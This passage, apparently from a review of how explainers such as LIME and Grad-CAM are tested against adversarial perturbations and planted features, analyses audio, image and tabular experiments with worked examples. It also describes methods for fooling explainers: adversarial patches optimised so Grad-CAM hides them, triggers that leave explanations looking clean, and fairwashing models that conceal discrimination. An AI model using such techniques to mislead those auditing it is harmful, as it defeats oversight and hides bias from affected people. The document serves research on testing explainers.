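The clean excerpt scores 0.40 and the attacked one 0.54, so the label flips. LIME ranks A first, which is correct as an explanation of the 0.54 score, because A might contain a violin that resembles a voice. Adding A's piece to the clean excerpt raises the score only to 0.42, which doesn't flip the label, while adding B's raises it to 0.52, which does. LIME fails the test without having made a mistake, because what caused the change differs from what explains the prediction, as it did for attacks confined to one region.

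The drawings fit this account. A thick shape on an excerpt without singing supplies much of the evidence for "sing", so both questions have the same answer and LIME finds it. Praher and colleagues conclude that local explanations can't reliably detect the important regions unless these are rather obvious. LIME's success may depend on how much of the score a change supplies rather than how obvious the change looks to a person, but their experiments vary both at once.

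### Which inputs the tests include

These tests can use only successful attacks, and many attacks on audio failed. The attack on the spectrogram changed the prediction for 28.4% of the excerpts, and the attack on the waveform changed it for 60.5%. In notes published with their code, Praher and colleagues suggest that many attacks failed because they altered entire songs. The excerpts overlap, so a single change affects several of them and may help the attack on one excerpt while hindering it on the next.

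The excerpts that flipped probably include many that were close to the threshold from the start. Praher and colleagues drew ten excerpts per song for each direction and attack, which keeps a few vulnerable songs from dominating the sample, but the sample still lacks the difficult excerpts. If those need more of the perturbation to flip, the label-flip rates for music in general would be lower for both the size baseline and LIME.

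The one-segment test makes a second selection, which matters more than the first. It keeps only excerpts that altering a single segment can flip, 52 of them in the spectrogram attack. A typical candidate is an excerpt whose score rises from 0.49 to 0.52. Attacking the rectangle added only 0.03 to the 0.49 already there, so a correct explanation of the 0.52 could easily rank several other rectangles higher. The test therefore tends to select excerpts in which the altered rectangle deserves the least credit for the score, and then counts it as an error when LIME credits something else.

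For photographs, the first kind of selection hardly matters, because the attack succeeded on more than 99.6% of the images for every network. The clean photograph should also contain little evidence for a randomly chosen target class, so the perturbation has to supply more of it. The low label-flip rates on photographs are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than those on music. The second kind of selection still affects the one-segment test, where a photograph of a beagle that the network almost classified as a basset hound is easy to flip.

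### How far the conclusion reaches

Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explainers struggle to find the parts of an input that are relevant to a prediction, regardless of domain, task or network. They present the explainers' failures as counterexamples to the original LIME paper's claim that LIME can faithfully explain any classifier.

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, but only if the explanation is wrong about the prediction. Missing the largest piece of a perturbation doesn't show that it is. The experiments do refute the more specific belief that the three segments LIME highlights are the ones an attack works through. Someone who used LIME to find out how an attacker had fooled the singing detector would usually get an incomplete answer, and often a misleading one.

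One audio task and five image classifiers are also too little evidence for a conclusion that holds "regardless of domain, task or network", and other audio experiments have gone much better. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tested explainers from the same family as LIME on a network that detects the word "little" in recorded speech, in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They knew when the word occurred, so they could measure the probability that an explainer gives a moment within the word a higher score than a moment outside it. This probability was close to 1 for every explainer.

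They also deliberately introduced a flaw by adding coughs to the "happy" recordings in a dataset of emotional speech, which made the network much better at recognising that class. Their best explainer ranked moments with a cough above other moments 92% of the time. The original labels stayed in place, so the network could still use the speaker's voice. In the example they show, a network trained without the coughs also gave the cough some weight. Even so, a developer looking at these explanations would have had a good chance of noticing the coughs.

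*Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) reports a similar success with phonemes, the sounds that make up words. The best of its LIME variants ranked the correct audio segment in its top three in 96% of cases.

These tasks are easier because the evidence is a compact event that the network more or less has to use, and because the explainers only had to locate it in time, while LIME on the singing detector also had to find the right frequency band. The ground truth is also weaker, since Bolaños and colleagues assume that the network uses only the event. But the results make it unlikely that explainers fail on audio in general. LIME and its relatives seem able to find strong, concentrated evidence, and they do badly when a faint change is spread over an input that already contains other evidence.

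Hoedt and colleagues recommend using adversarial perturbations and dataset modifications, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, as ground truth instead of human judgement about which parts of an input should matter. They want to avoid confirmation bias, because people accept a map that highlights what they expected, as the drawings on the spectrogram illustrate. The objections to the label-flip test do not weaken this argument, because an annotator has even less information about what the network uses than the test provides.

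They also advise running several explainers and comparing them, since LIME fell below the baseline on audio but did best on photographs. The advice is sensible, but part of that reversal may be due to the different attacks used on audio and photographs. And on an ordinary input, comparing explainers can't show which one to believe.

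## Inputs optimised against the model, and attack size as a score

In the tests on photographs and music, much of the evidence for the new label could come from parts of the input that the attack didn't change. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Do Explanations Explain?* by starting from an image of random noise. With the network's weights fixed, they optimise small patches on the noise until each patch has a chosen effect on the output. Optimising the patches against the network removes the need to guess which features it learned.

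### Patches with a chosen effect

Write $\Phi_a(X_S)$ for the network's output for class $a$ when the noise image $X$ contains the patches in $S$. One patch, $p$, drives class $a$. A second patch, $n$, drives another class but should have no effect on $a$, so the optimiser adds a penalty to its loss:

$$\big(\Phi_a(X_{\{p,n\}}) - \Phi_a(X_{\{p\}})\big)^2 + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{n\}}) - \Phi_a(X)\big)^2$$

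The two terms measure the effect of $n$ on class $a$ with and without $p$ in the image. If both are zero, $n$ is a null feature for $a$. Shapley averaging over the two patches then gives $n$ no credit, and an explainer applied to class $a$ should do the same.

Similar penalties produce three more tests. In the first, two patches drive different classes, so the map should move from one patch to the other when the class being explained changes. In the second, a single patch drives one class without affecting another. In the third, either of two patches is enough for the same class, so the two should share the attribution.

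An unconstrained optimiser tends to get stuck in trivial solutions, so Khakzar and colleagues generate the patches with an untrained network whose structure favours natural-looking patterns. They mention adversarial patches as another way to make the features, but the experiments they describe use the untrained network.

The table gives the results for an ImageNet classifier. Lower values are better in the first three columns, and higher values are better in the last. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. IBA replaces internal features with noise to find the region that carries the predictive information.

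| Explainer | Null patch | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes | Two sufficient patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Full-Grad | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
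| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| IBA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.68 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the first score as the null patch's share of the total attribution. Values of 1.00 and 1.03 make more sense if the score divides by the attribution on the other patch, so that 1 means the explainer gives both patches equal attribution. Full-Grad also produced nearly the same map for two classes, even though a different patch drove each class. It was the best explainer at finding Rattenberry's watermark on X-rays. A method that highlights any conspicuous patch would produce both results.

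The last column is hard to use because it reports the correlation, over many images, between the attributions of the two patches, not how equally they share attribution. An explainer that always gave one patch nine times as much as the other could score 1. One that divided a fixed total 49 to 51 in some images and 51 to 49 in others would score −1. Khakzar and colleagues also advise caution here, because guided backpropagation probably highlights both patches for the same reason that it highlights the null patch.

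### Can a null patch deserve attribution?

The penalty only pushes the null patch's effect towards zero, although Khakzar and colleagues say their framework guarantees that the patch contributes nothing. They found the loss terms difficult to balance, and they give no figure for the effect that remained.

Even a perfect null patch can contain parts that affect the output. If one half raises the output for class $a$ by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, the two effects cancel. An explainer that scores pixels and ignores the signs would correctly highlight both halves and fail the test. The plain gradient can also fail without being wrong, because the penalty compares the output with and without the patch and doesn't constrain the slope at either point.

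The two-class test also has a gap, because it only requires that $p$ not affect the other class while that class's own patch is present. If $p$ alone would raise the other class's output, Shapley averaging gives $p$ some credit for it, and the test counts that credit as an error.

Zhang and colleagues, including Khakzar, later objected on similar grounds that generated patches may look unlike anything in the training data, and that it is unclear which parts of a patch contribute and how. They concluded that such patches don't supply ground truth, and built their networks by hand instead. I think the objection weakens the evidence from the small differences in the table more than the evidence from the large ones.

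 Full-Grad's nearly unchanged map remains difficult to excuse.

### A dog that leaves the output alone

Yang and Kim also optimise a feature to have no effect, but on real scenes. For BAM's input independence rate, they add a dog to a scene $x$ and adjust the dog's pixels until the network responds almost as it did to the scene alone. The optimiser looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 - \eta\,\|\delta\|_2 + R$$

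Here $f$ gives the scores for all classes. The second term rewards a large change, and $R$ keeps the pixel values valid and discourages changes outside the dog's region. In one example, the dog was still clearly visible, and the scores moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with a score vector of length 31.9.

If $g_c$ is the average attribution in the dog's region, the rate is the share of images in which it barely moves:

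$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g_c(f,x_n+\delta_n)-g_c(f,x_n)|}{g_c(f,x_n)} < 0.1\right]$$

Yang and Kim set the 10% limit by eye, at the point where they could see a difference in some of the maps. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. Most of the other explainers gave the region much more attribution in over 80% of the images once the dog was added. Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the input, as integrated gradients does, contributes to this because the dog changes the input so visibly.

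An explainer that returned the same map for every image would score 100%, so the rate is only useful alongside BAM's other scores. The rate can also penalise a correct map. For example, a model that computes $2x_1 - x_2$ outputs 1 for both $(1,1)$ and $(2,3)$. The gradient is $(2,-1)$ at both inputs, so it passes automatically. Gradient times input changes from $(2,-1)$ to $(4,-3)$, and both attributions sum to the correct output. But Yang and Kim count only positive attributions, which double from 2 to 4. Evidence for and against a class could likewise cancel out within the dog.

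In a real network the gradient can change too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises work showing that tiny perturbations can transform a gradient map while barely changing the prediction. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its slope jumps at the border between two pieces even though its output doesn't. A map that changes there may correctly reflect the new slope.

### How small an attack succeeds

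Both of these tests need someone to decide where the attribution belongs. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, do without that decision. They measure how far an attacker has to move the input to change its label when only the features in a set $S$ may change:

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x),\quad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

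In this formula, $f$ returns the predicted label. An explainer marks its top features, and Hsieh and colleagues compute the smallest attack on those features and the smallest attack on all the others. The first should be small, because slight changes to important features should be enough to change the label, and the second should be large, because the important features stay fixed. This test doesn't need a colour to stand for "missing". If black means missing, removal tests can't detect that a black dog is important.

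Suppose a model computes $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 0x_3$ and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero. The input $(0,4,7)$ scores 12. The smallest attack that changes the output by altering only a given set of features has length 12 divided by the length of those features' weight vector, plus slightly more to cross the boundary.

| Marked feature | Smallest attack on it | Smallest attack on the others |
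| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 12/4 = 3 | 12/3 = 4 |
| $x_2$ | 12/3 = 4 | 12/4 = 3 |
| $x_3$ | Impossible | 12/5 = 2.4 |

Both scores rank $x_1$ first, yet $x_1$ is zero in this input and the whole 12 comes from $x_2$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley averaging attribute all of it to $x_2$. Attack size ranks highest the feature through which the answer is easiest to change, which may not be the feature that produced it. Hsieh and colleagues see this as a strength. On handwritten digits, their own explainer also marks black areas where an extra stroke would turn a 7 into something else.

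An earlier paper, *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), scores an explanation using only the attack on the unmarked features, the right-hand column of the table. Marking more features can only raise this score, so *c-Eval* compares explanations of about the same size. For a linear model with two classes, either column can be calculated from the other, given the size of the smallest attack on all the features together. Here that size is 2.4, and $1/3^2 + 1/4^2 = 1/2.4^2$. The relation held approximately in the paper's examples from three image classifiers. Where it holds, measuring the second attack adds little information.

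In Vu and colleagues' test on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, the attack had a length of 0.630 with LIME's explanation held fixed and 0.615 with a plain patch from the centre of the picture held fixed. A faster attack gave 1.312 and 1.296. LIME scored slightly higher both times, but the choice of attack made far more difference than the choice of explanation. They also support their score by showing that it agrees with earlier rankings of explainers, some of which rest on human judgement.

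### Necessity and sufficiency without a right answer

Hsieh and colleagues describe features that score well as loosely necessary and sufficient. If a small attack on the marked features changes the label, the label depends on those features staying roughly as they are. The marked features largely secure the label by themselves if only a large attack on the other features can change it.

The OR function shows why both scores are needed. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on, an attack on $x_1$ alone fails, just as it would on a feature the model ignores. But fixing $x_1$ keeps the output the same however the other features change, so the sufficiency score distinguishes $x_1$ from an ignored feature.

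Attack size is a fact about the model, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct. It can rank two explanations of the same length, but it can't show that both are bad, as a planted watermark can. The best possible score for a large network is also unknown, because computing the smallest attack exactly is intractable even for one set of features, and finding the best score would mean searching through all the sets.

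A successful attack proves that a change of that size is enough, but Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that a failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists. An explanation can therefore look sufficient only because the attack missed a change that does exist.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) replaces the attack with a proof for models that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. A set counts as sufficient if fixing it guarantees the same prediction for every change to the other features within a given radius. The standard search starts with all the features and drops each one if the guarantee still holds without it. With the OR function and a large enough radius, it would keep $x_1$ or $x_2$ depending on which it tried to drop first,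 so even a proof of sufficiency doesn't identify a single right answer.

### Explainers built for the score

An explainer can run the same attacks as the test and optimise the score directly, whereas it can't target a planted watermark without being given its location. Hsieh and colleagues' explainer, Greedy-AS, optimises the score by building up a set of features step by step, using thousands of sampled sets to estimate how much each candidate would improve the score in combination with others. It came first on both scores on all three datasets. On ImageNet, it scored 44.0 for attacks on the marked features (lower is better), against 45.5 for the plain gradient, 56.1 for randomly chosen pixels and 60.0 for SHAP. Hsieh and colleagues concede that this may not be surprising, since they designed the method for the score.

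They suggest that the plain gradient does well because it needs no reference value. The linear example offers a simpler reason. The gradient there consists of the model's weights, and marking the features with the largest weights gives the best possible result on both scores.

The advantage is more direct in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations* (Valle, Pimentel and Veloso, 2020). The paper multiplies an explainer's map by the sign of the loss gradient and measures how far the image has to move in that direction before the label changes. It repeats this with the inverted map, and the score is the difference between the two distances. On VGG-16, the plain gradient had a median score of 81, and the other five explainers had medians of 16 to 43. But multiplying the size of a gradient by its sign gives the gradient itself, which is the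 direction in which the loss rises fastest. Valle and colleagues' processing of the maps makes this match inexact, and on the unprocessed maps the gradient's median was higher still, at 137.

Fel and colleagues tested Greedy-AS against ten other explainers on ImageNet. It was best by a wide margin on attacks on the marked features and last on Insertion, the test that adds pixels to a blank picture. Hsieh and colleagues had found it best on Insertion, with a different network. Fel and colleagues attribute part of its success to the explainer and the score using the same attack. Their own explainer, EVA, uses proven limits on the network's output instead of an attack, though on ImageNet it has to estimate some of these limits by sampling. EVA is also favoured by the attack score, since *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) contains a proof that, under certain assumptions, EVA finds the best set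 for that score once the set is large enough.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the more general point that, for each such metric, a search procedure can find the explanation with the best value. It therefore proposes using the search as an explainer, and reports that one built for two removal scores did about as well as LIME or better in a range of tests. This is reasonable for someone who wants exactly what the metric measures, but a high score on that metric is then no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

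### Newer tests of necessity and sufficiency

Several papers from 2026 address the same two questions but change the features without an adversarial attack. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) scores one set of features for a whole region of inputs. To test sufficiency, it takes the marked features from an input inside the region and the rest from other inputs, then checks whether the output stays in the expected range. The replacement values are real, but the resulting combinations may not occur in real data.

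*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) found that, on data for judging oil and gas prospects, LIME and SHAP sometimes rank features differently than necessity or sufficiency would. This does not necessarily mean the explainer is wrong, since in the linear example a correct division of credit also disagreed with attack size.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies the idea to the features that language models cite when they explain their answers. To test sufficiency, it keeps one feature, removes or masks the others that can change, and runs each altered input three times. It then compares the lowest-scoring of the top three cited features with the highest-scoring feature the model left out. If the omitted feature scores higher, the explanation has left out a feature that mattered more, by this measure, than one it cited. This test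 doesn't require deciding beforehand which features the model should cite.

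## How the two kinds of ground truth compare

Dataset modification and adversarial perturbation both provide a known answer for an explainer to find. With dataset modification, the answer is what a model must rely on to be accurate over many inputs, whereas with adversarial perturbation it is why one prediction changed.

| | Dataset modification | Adversarial perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model tested | A model trained on the altered data | Any model, including one already in use |
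| Claim supported | The model needs the planted region to be as accurate as it is | A change to certain features switched one prediction |
| Main cost | Training, often of many networks | Running an optimiser on every input |
| Control over size and visibility | The experimenter sets both freely | The experimenter sets the region and a limit, but strict limits make attacks fail |
| Inputs | Familiar to the model, though the planted feature is artificial | Often natural to the eye, but possibly unlike the training data |
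| How it can fail | The rest of the input still predicts the label, or the model compares the planted region with its surroundings | The prediction also rests on features that the attack left alone |

With adversarial perturbations, a hospital can test an explainer on the same network it uses to detect cancer. To test the explainer with a planted watermark, it has to train another network and assume that the explainer behaves the same way on both. He et al. made the two networks more similar by further training an already trained network on data with a trigger. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 65.5% to 63.6% on Tiny ImageNet. The resulting network still differs from the original, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that it treats natural features the same way.

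A planted feature supports a statistical claim. A network with 95% accuracy on random labels must use the watermark, but on any one image it could be responding to something else. An adversarial attack gives certainty about a single pair of inputs but no information about how the network handles the rest of the data.

Both kinds of ground truth can also mark too large an area. A network may need only two digits of a watermark, and an attack may alter pixels that did not contribute to the change in prediction.

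### Cost, control and natural inputs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks for their main test alone, but they did so before running any explainer, so they only had to explain test images. ROAR, which retrains after removing pixels, needs an explanation for every training image and new networks for every explainer. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues made a related test about 100 times faster by retraining only the network's final layer, with 10% of the data and 10% of the passes through it. The same shortcut might reduce the computation needed for planting features, but only features that the earlier layers already detect.

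Attacks need no training, but they can still take a lot of computation. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, ran 750 optimisation steps on each of 50,000 photographs, or 37.5 million steps in total.

An experimenter can change a watermark's font size while keeping everything else fixed. In an adversarial attack, however, the size of the perturbed region also affects whether the attack works, so a collection of successful attacks on small regions contains mostly images that were easy to attack.

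Planted watermarks look artificial to a person, but the network was trained on images that contain them. Removal tests without retraining use altered images of a kind that was not in the training data. He et al. ran a detector for unusual inputs on CIFAR-10. It flagged 10% of the ordinary test images, 64% of the images with their top-ranked pixels removed, and nearly all the images that kept only those pixels on a black background.

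This kind of damage can hide the differences between explainers. In one example, a network had classified a piece of code as vulnerable to attack. Deleting the 20% of words that gradient saliency or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

### A watermark and a thousand pixels

A small model shows how the two kinds of ground truth can contradict each other. Let $m$ be 1 if an image has a watermark and 0 if it doesn't, and let each of 1,000 pixels $x_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The model computes

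$$s = 4m - 2 + 0.02\sum_{i=1}^{1000} x_i$$

and outputs "positive" if $s$ is above zero. The average score is $+2$ with the watermark and $-2$ without it. The pixels add or subtract a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.63. They would need to contribute more than 2 in the wrong direction to overrule the watermark, which happens in fewer than one image in 1,000.

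In the bird experiments with random labels, the watermark determines the label. A model that ignored the watermark could get only 50% of the images right, but the trained model gets 99.9%. It must be using the watermark, so a correct map highlights it.

A typical watermarked image has 500 pixels at $+1$ and 500 at $-1$, and its score is $+2$. Lowering every pixel by 0.11 lowers the score by $0.02 \times 1000 \times 0.11 = 2.2$ to $-0.2$, which switches the output to "negative". The pixels caused the switch, since the watermark did not change, so under this ground truth a correct map highlights the pixels and leaves the watermark out.

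Both maps are correct, though they highlight no features in common. One highlights the watermark, which explains why the model is right about nearly all images. The other highlights the pixels that changed the model's answer for this image. The effects of these pixels mostly cancel out in ordinary images, but the attack changes all 1,000 pixels so that their tiny effects add up.

Which map an explainer produces depends on its reference input, the input it compares the image with. For a linear model like this one, integrated gradients and Shapley averaging both multiply each feature's weight by its difference from the reference. Applied to the attacked image, they give:

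| Reference input | Credit for the watermark | Total credit for the pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No watermark, all pixels at 0 | 4 | −2.2 |
| The same image before the attack | 0 | −2.2 |
| No watermark, all pixels at −1 (black) | 4 | 17.8 |

The watermark is the most important feature with the first reference, as the planted ground truth requires, and the pixels get all the credit with the second, as the adversarial ground truth requires. A user who doesn't know about the attack has no clean copy to use as the reference, so an explainer with its usual settings will tend to fail the adversarial test here. The black reference puts most of the credit on the pixels because half of them are far from black, not because of the attack, and it would do the same for the clean image.

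The scoring rule can also reverse the result. On the clean image, the first reference assigns 4 to the watermark and $+0.02$ or $-0.02$ to each pixel. The pixel values sum to zero, so a method that scores the pixels as one segment gives the watermark all the credit. But Attr% sums absolute values, which total 20 for the individual pixels, so the watermark's share is only 4/24, or 17%. An explainer that describes the formula exactly would therefore score poorly on the planted test.

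How closely the two kinds of ground truth agree also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose the attack could fade the watermark gradually. An attack that limits the largest change to any feature would move the watermark and every pixel by the same amount, and the watermark would account for 17% of the change in score. An attack that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change would move each feature in proportion to its weight. The watermark would then move 200 times as far as a pixel and account for 98% of the change in score, so the two kinds of ground truth would nearly agree.

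*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes between forcing a feature to its reference value and measuring how the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is known. The two give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, as the watermark and the pixels are in this example. In the data where every dog stood in front of bamboo, the two sets of values could differ greatly.

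### Why the explainers' rankings differ

No explainer did well in every experiment. The table lists some of the largest reversals.

| Explainer | Did well on | Did badly on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Attacks on one coloured region; square triggers with corrected scoring | Adversarial patches; triggers on Tiny ImageNet; perturbed music |
| Grad-CAM | Large objects pasted into scenes; patches with no effect on the class | Small watermarks; square triggers |
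| Full-Grad | A watermark on X-rays | Telling which patch drove which class |
| Integrated gradients | Following a trigger's effect as it grew | Counting colours with a black baseline |

Each explainer has successes and failures with both planted and perturbed features, so the type of feature doesn't fully explain the results. Grad-CAM's maps are so coarse that its results vary more with the size of the target than with how the experimenter made it.

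LIME's results depend on how well its segments fit the target. Its usual segments suit evenly coloured regions and sharp-edged squares. In the tests by Hoedt and colleagues, LIME's lead nearly vanished when it used a grid of squares instead of those segments.

Scoring explains much of the rest. LIME rose from last or joint last place to first when Ya and colleagues changed how they selected the highlighted pixels. Cai and colleagues found that the signs of the scores matter just as much. ROAR had ranked several well-known explainers no better than random. It removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores stay in the picture. These often lie on the object, so the retrained network can still recognise it. When Cai and colleagues instead removed features by the absolute size of their integrated gradients scores, accuracy fell 6% below the result for random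 removal, as it should for a useful ranking.

Negative attributions on the object are not necessarily errors. Suppose two classes both have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 50%. A feature then adds 1 to the first class's score and 2 to the second's. The first class's score rises, but its probability drops to 27%. For the first class, an explainer should give this feature positive credit when explaining the score and negative credit when explaining the probability. A benchmark that compares one explainer's attributions for scores with another's attributions for probabilities is therefore comparing explanations of different quantities.

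Guided backpropagation is the clearest case of a weakness that these details can't explain, because the weakness appeared in two experiments with different metrics. Yang and Kim planted objects in images and found that the method's maps hardly changed between their object and scene networks. Khakzar and colleagues used optimised patches and found that its maps hardly changed between two classes, even though a single patch drove only one of them.

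### Faint features

In the bird experiments, SHAP put more of its attribution on watermarks in a larger font. In the music experiments, LIME found shapes that Praher and colleagues had drawn on a spectrogram but often missed the pieces of an inaudible perturbation. Both results suggest that explainers find obvious features more easily than faint ones. If so, they would be least useful for finding the features that people are likely to miss.

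However, the two experiments changed more than visibility. The larger font also covered more pixels, and the drawings supplied more of the evidence for the new label. When Yang and colleagues changed only a watermark's opacity, the explainers did not recover more of it.

How much a feature contributes may therefore matter more than how visible it is to a person. In the example with 1,000 pixels, the watermark adds 4 to the score whether it is bright or barely visible. An experiment could test this by training networks to respond equally strongly to faint and bright marks of the same size, then checking whether the explainers still miss the faint ones.

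### Do the results carry over to natural features?

People want explainers to find features that no experimenter planted, such as tumours and wing shapes. Researchers cannot directly check whether an explainer does this, because removing a natural feature may introduce artefacts, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* points out.

He and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because one of their three tests uses no trigger and only checks whether explanations stabilize during ordinary training. On three image datasets, integrated gradients, its squared and noise-averaged version, and occlusion performed best on this test and also did well on the two tests with triggers. The same three methods performed best on handwritten digits when He and colleagues added or removed the digits' own pixels.

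That agreement is encouraging, but a map can become stable without being correct, and the digits are the easiest of the three datasets. On the two harder ones, adding and removing pixels did not distinguish between the explainers, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the ranking from the triggers.

Explainer rankings don't always carry over from one planted trigger to another, either. Integrated gradients had the highest average correlation on film reviews, at 0.82, but did poorly on a network that detects malicious PDF files from binary features. Gradient saliency was among the best on that network, with 0.66. If changing the task can reorder the explainers even when the planting method stays the same, switching from planted to natural features could reorder them too.

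Planted features are probably easier to find than natural ones of similar importance. Networks learn triggers unusually strongly, and an activation oracle did much worse on model organisms whose training was more realistic. A method's high score on a planted feature is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well it will do on natural ones.

Failures on these tests generalise more readily than successes, but only to similar features. If an explainer can't find a hospital tag in a network that depends on it, its maps are poor evidence that another network ignores such tags. The explainer might still find a large tumour, especially if it missed the tag because its maps are coarse.

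### Attacks that also mislead the explainer

Subramanya and colleagues turned the attack against the explainer itself. They placed a patch covering 8% of the picture in a corner and optimised its pixels until VGG-19 gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as "soccer ball" for a French bulldog. The patch $z$ minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}(\tilde{x}, t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} \hat{G}^t_i(\tilde{x})$$

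where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the patch, $t$ is the wrong class, and $\hat{G}^t$ is Grad-CAM's map for that class, scaled to add up to 1. The first term makes the attack work. The second penalises any attribution inside the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

| Patch | Images switched to the chosen class | Grad-CAM's attribution inside the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the penalty | 99.98% | 76.3% |
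| With the penalty | 77.9% | 6.8% |

A map that spread its attribution evenly would put 8.2% inside the patch, so Grad-CAM gave the patch, which caused the error, less attribution per pixel than the rest of the image. The objection to Göpfert's test, that evidence outside the attacked region may also support the new label, is weaker here because a photograph of a bulldog contains little evidence for a soccer ball, and most of it must come from the patch.

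Grad-CAM may still be right about which of the network's internal units matter. A unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a wide area of the picture, and Grad-CAM shows where the unit is, not which pixels activated it. A patch in the corner could work by activating units some distance away. People normally read the map as showing which pixels matter, so it would mislead them even if it identified the right units.

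The patches also affected occlusion, although Subramanya and colleagues had not optimised against it. On a network with extra training to improve its Grad-CAM maps, the share of occlusion's attribution inside the patch fell from 80% to 32%. That is still almost four times the patch's share of the picture, so someone looking at the map could well notice the patch, although the researchers describe it as hidden from occlusion too.

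Grad-CAM put almost no attribution on a few patches that were made without any penalty. On the same network, an ordinary patch made for the class "bus" switched 93% of test images to that class, and Grad-CAM put 0.0% of its attribution on the patch. For the class "plant", the figures were 99% and 1.1%. So misleading maps can occur without anyone trying to produce them, although most ordinary patches showed up clearly.

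Planted triggers can mislead explainers too. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks in which a trigger switches the prediction while the explanation either points to something else or looks the same as it would for a clean network. As a defence, they describe averaging the maps of several explainers, since an attacker usually targets only one. The partial effect on occlusion suggests this helps but doesn't fully protect against such attacks.

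### A fair test or a peculiar one?

Adversarial inputs are unusual because an optimiser searched for the inputs the network handles worst. In the example with 1,000 pixels, the attack shifted the score by 2.2, about three and a half times the standard deviation of the pixels' normal contribution. An explainer that ignored those pixels would fail on the attacked image but describe almost all ordinary images well, so the failure hardly matters to someone who only has ordinary images.

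Adversarial perturbations are a fair test for an explainer meant for suspicious inputs. The network does give the wrong answer for the attacked image, and faithfulness concerns what the network does. People also turn to explainers when a prediction is surprising, and an attack is one possible reason for the surprise.

Subramanya and colleagues ran both patch attacks and attacks on the whole image. They say that a whole-image attack does not necessarily show an explainer to be wrong, because the change could have strengthened real evidence anywhere in the picture. By that standard, the tests that alter whole recordings and photographs are weaker evidence against explainers than the tests with patches.

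An attack with the penalty measures the worst case. Its success shows that a person can't rely on Grad-CAM to expose an attacker who knows about it, but it doesn't show how often the maps mislead when nobody is trying to deceive.

### The case for doing without ground truth

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues against comparing explanations with a fixed right answer. It sets out three principles for judging explanations of tabular data. An evaluation should allow the best explanation to change with the input (local contextualization) and with the model (model relativism), and it should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs (on-manifold evaluation).

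Common ground truths violate the first two. An annotator's box around an object is the same for every model. The coefficients of a linear model, which some benchmarks use as the right answer, are the same for every input. Rawal and colleagues also show that scores based on signs and ranks can be the same for different models. For example, an explanation that ranks the first of two positive features higher gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

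Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation picks can predict the model's output:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions for an input.
2. Find the $k$ inputs in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input and record how often the prediction is right.

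In their example, the data form four clusters centred on $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, and the model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For an input at $(2,2)$, if the explanation picks $x_1$, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1, so the prediction is correct. If it picks $x_2$, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the output is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so the prediction is no better than a guess.

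Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on fairwashing, the practice of hiding a model's discrimination behind an innocent explanation. They used models that decide by race or gender on real inputs but respond to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate. In all ten settings, AXE gave the highest score to explanations that named the protected feature. These explanations scored 0.96 or more, while those that named the harmless feature scored 0.68 to 0.77. Of two metrics that perturb the input, one failed in three settings and the other in seven.

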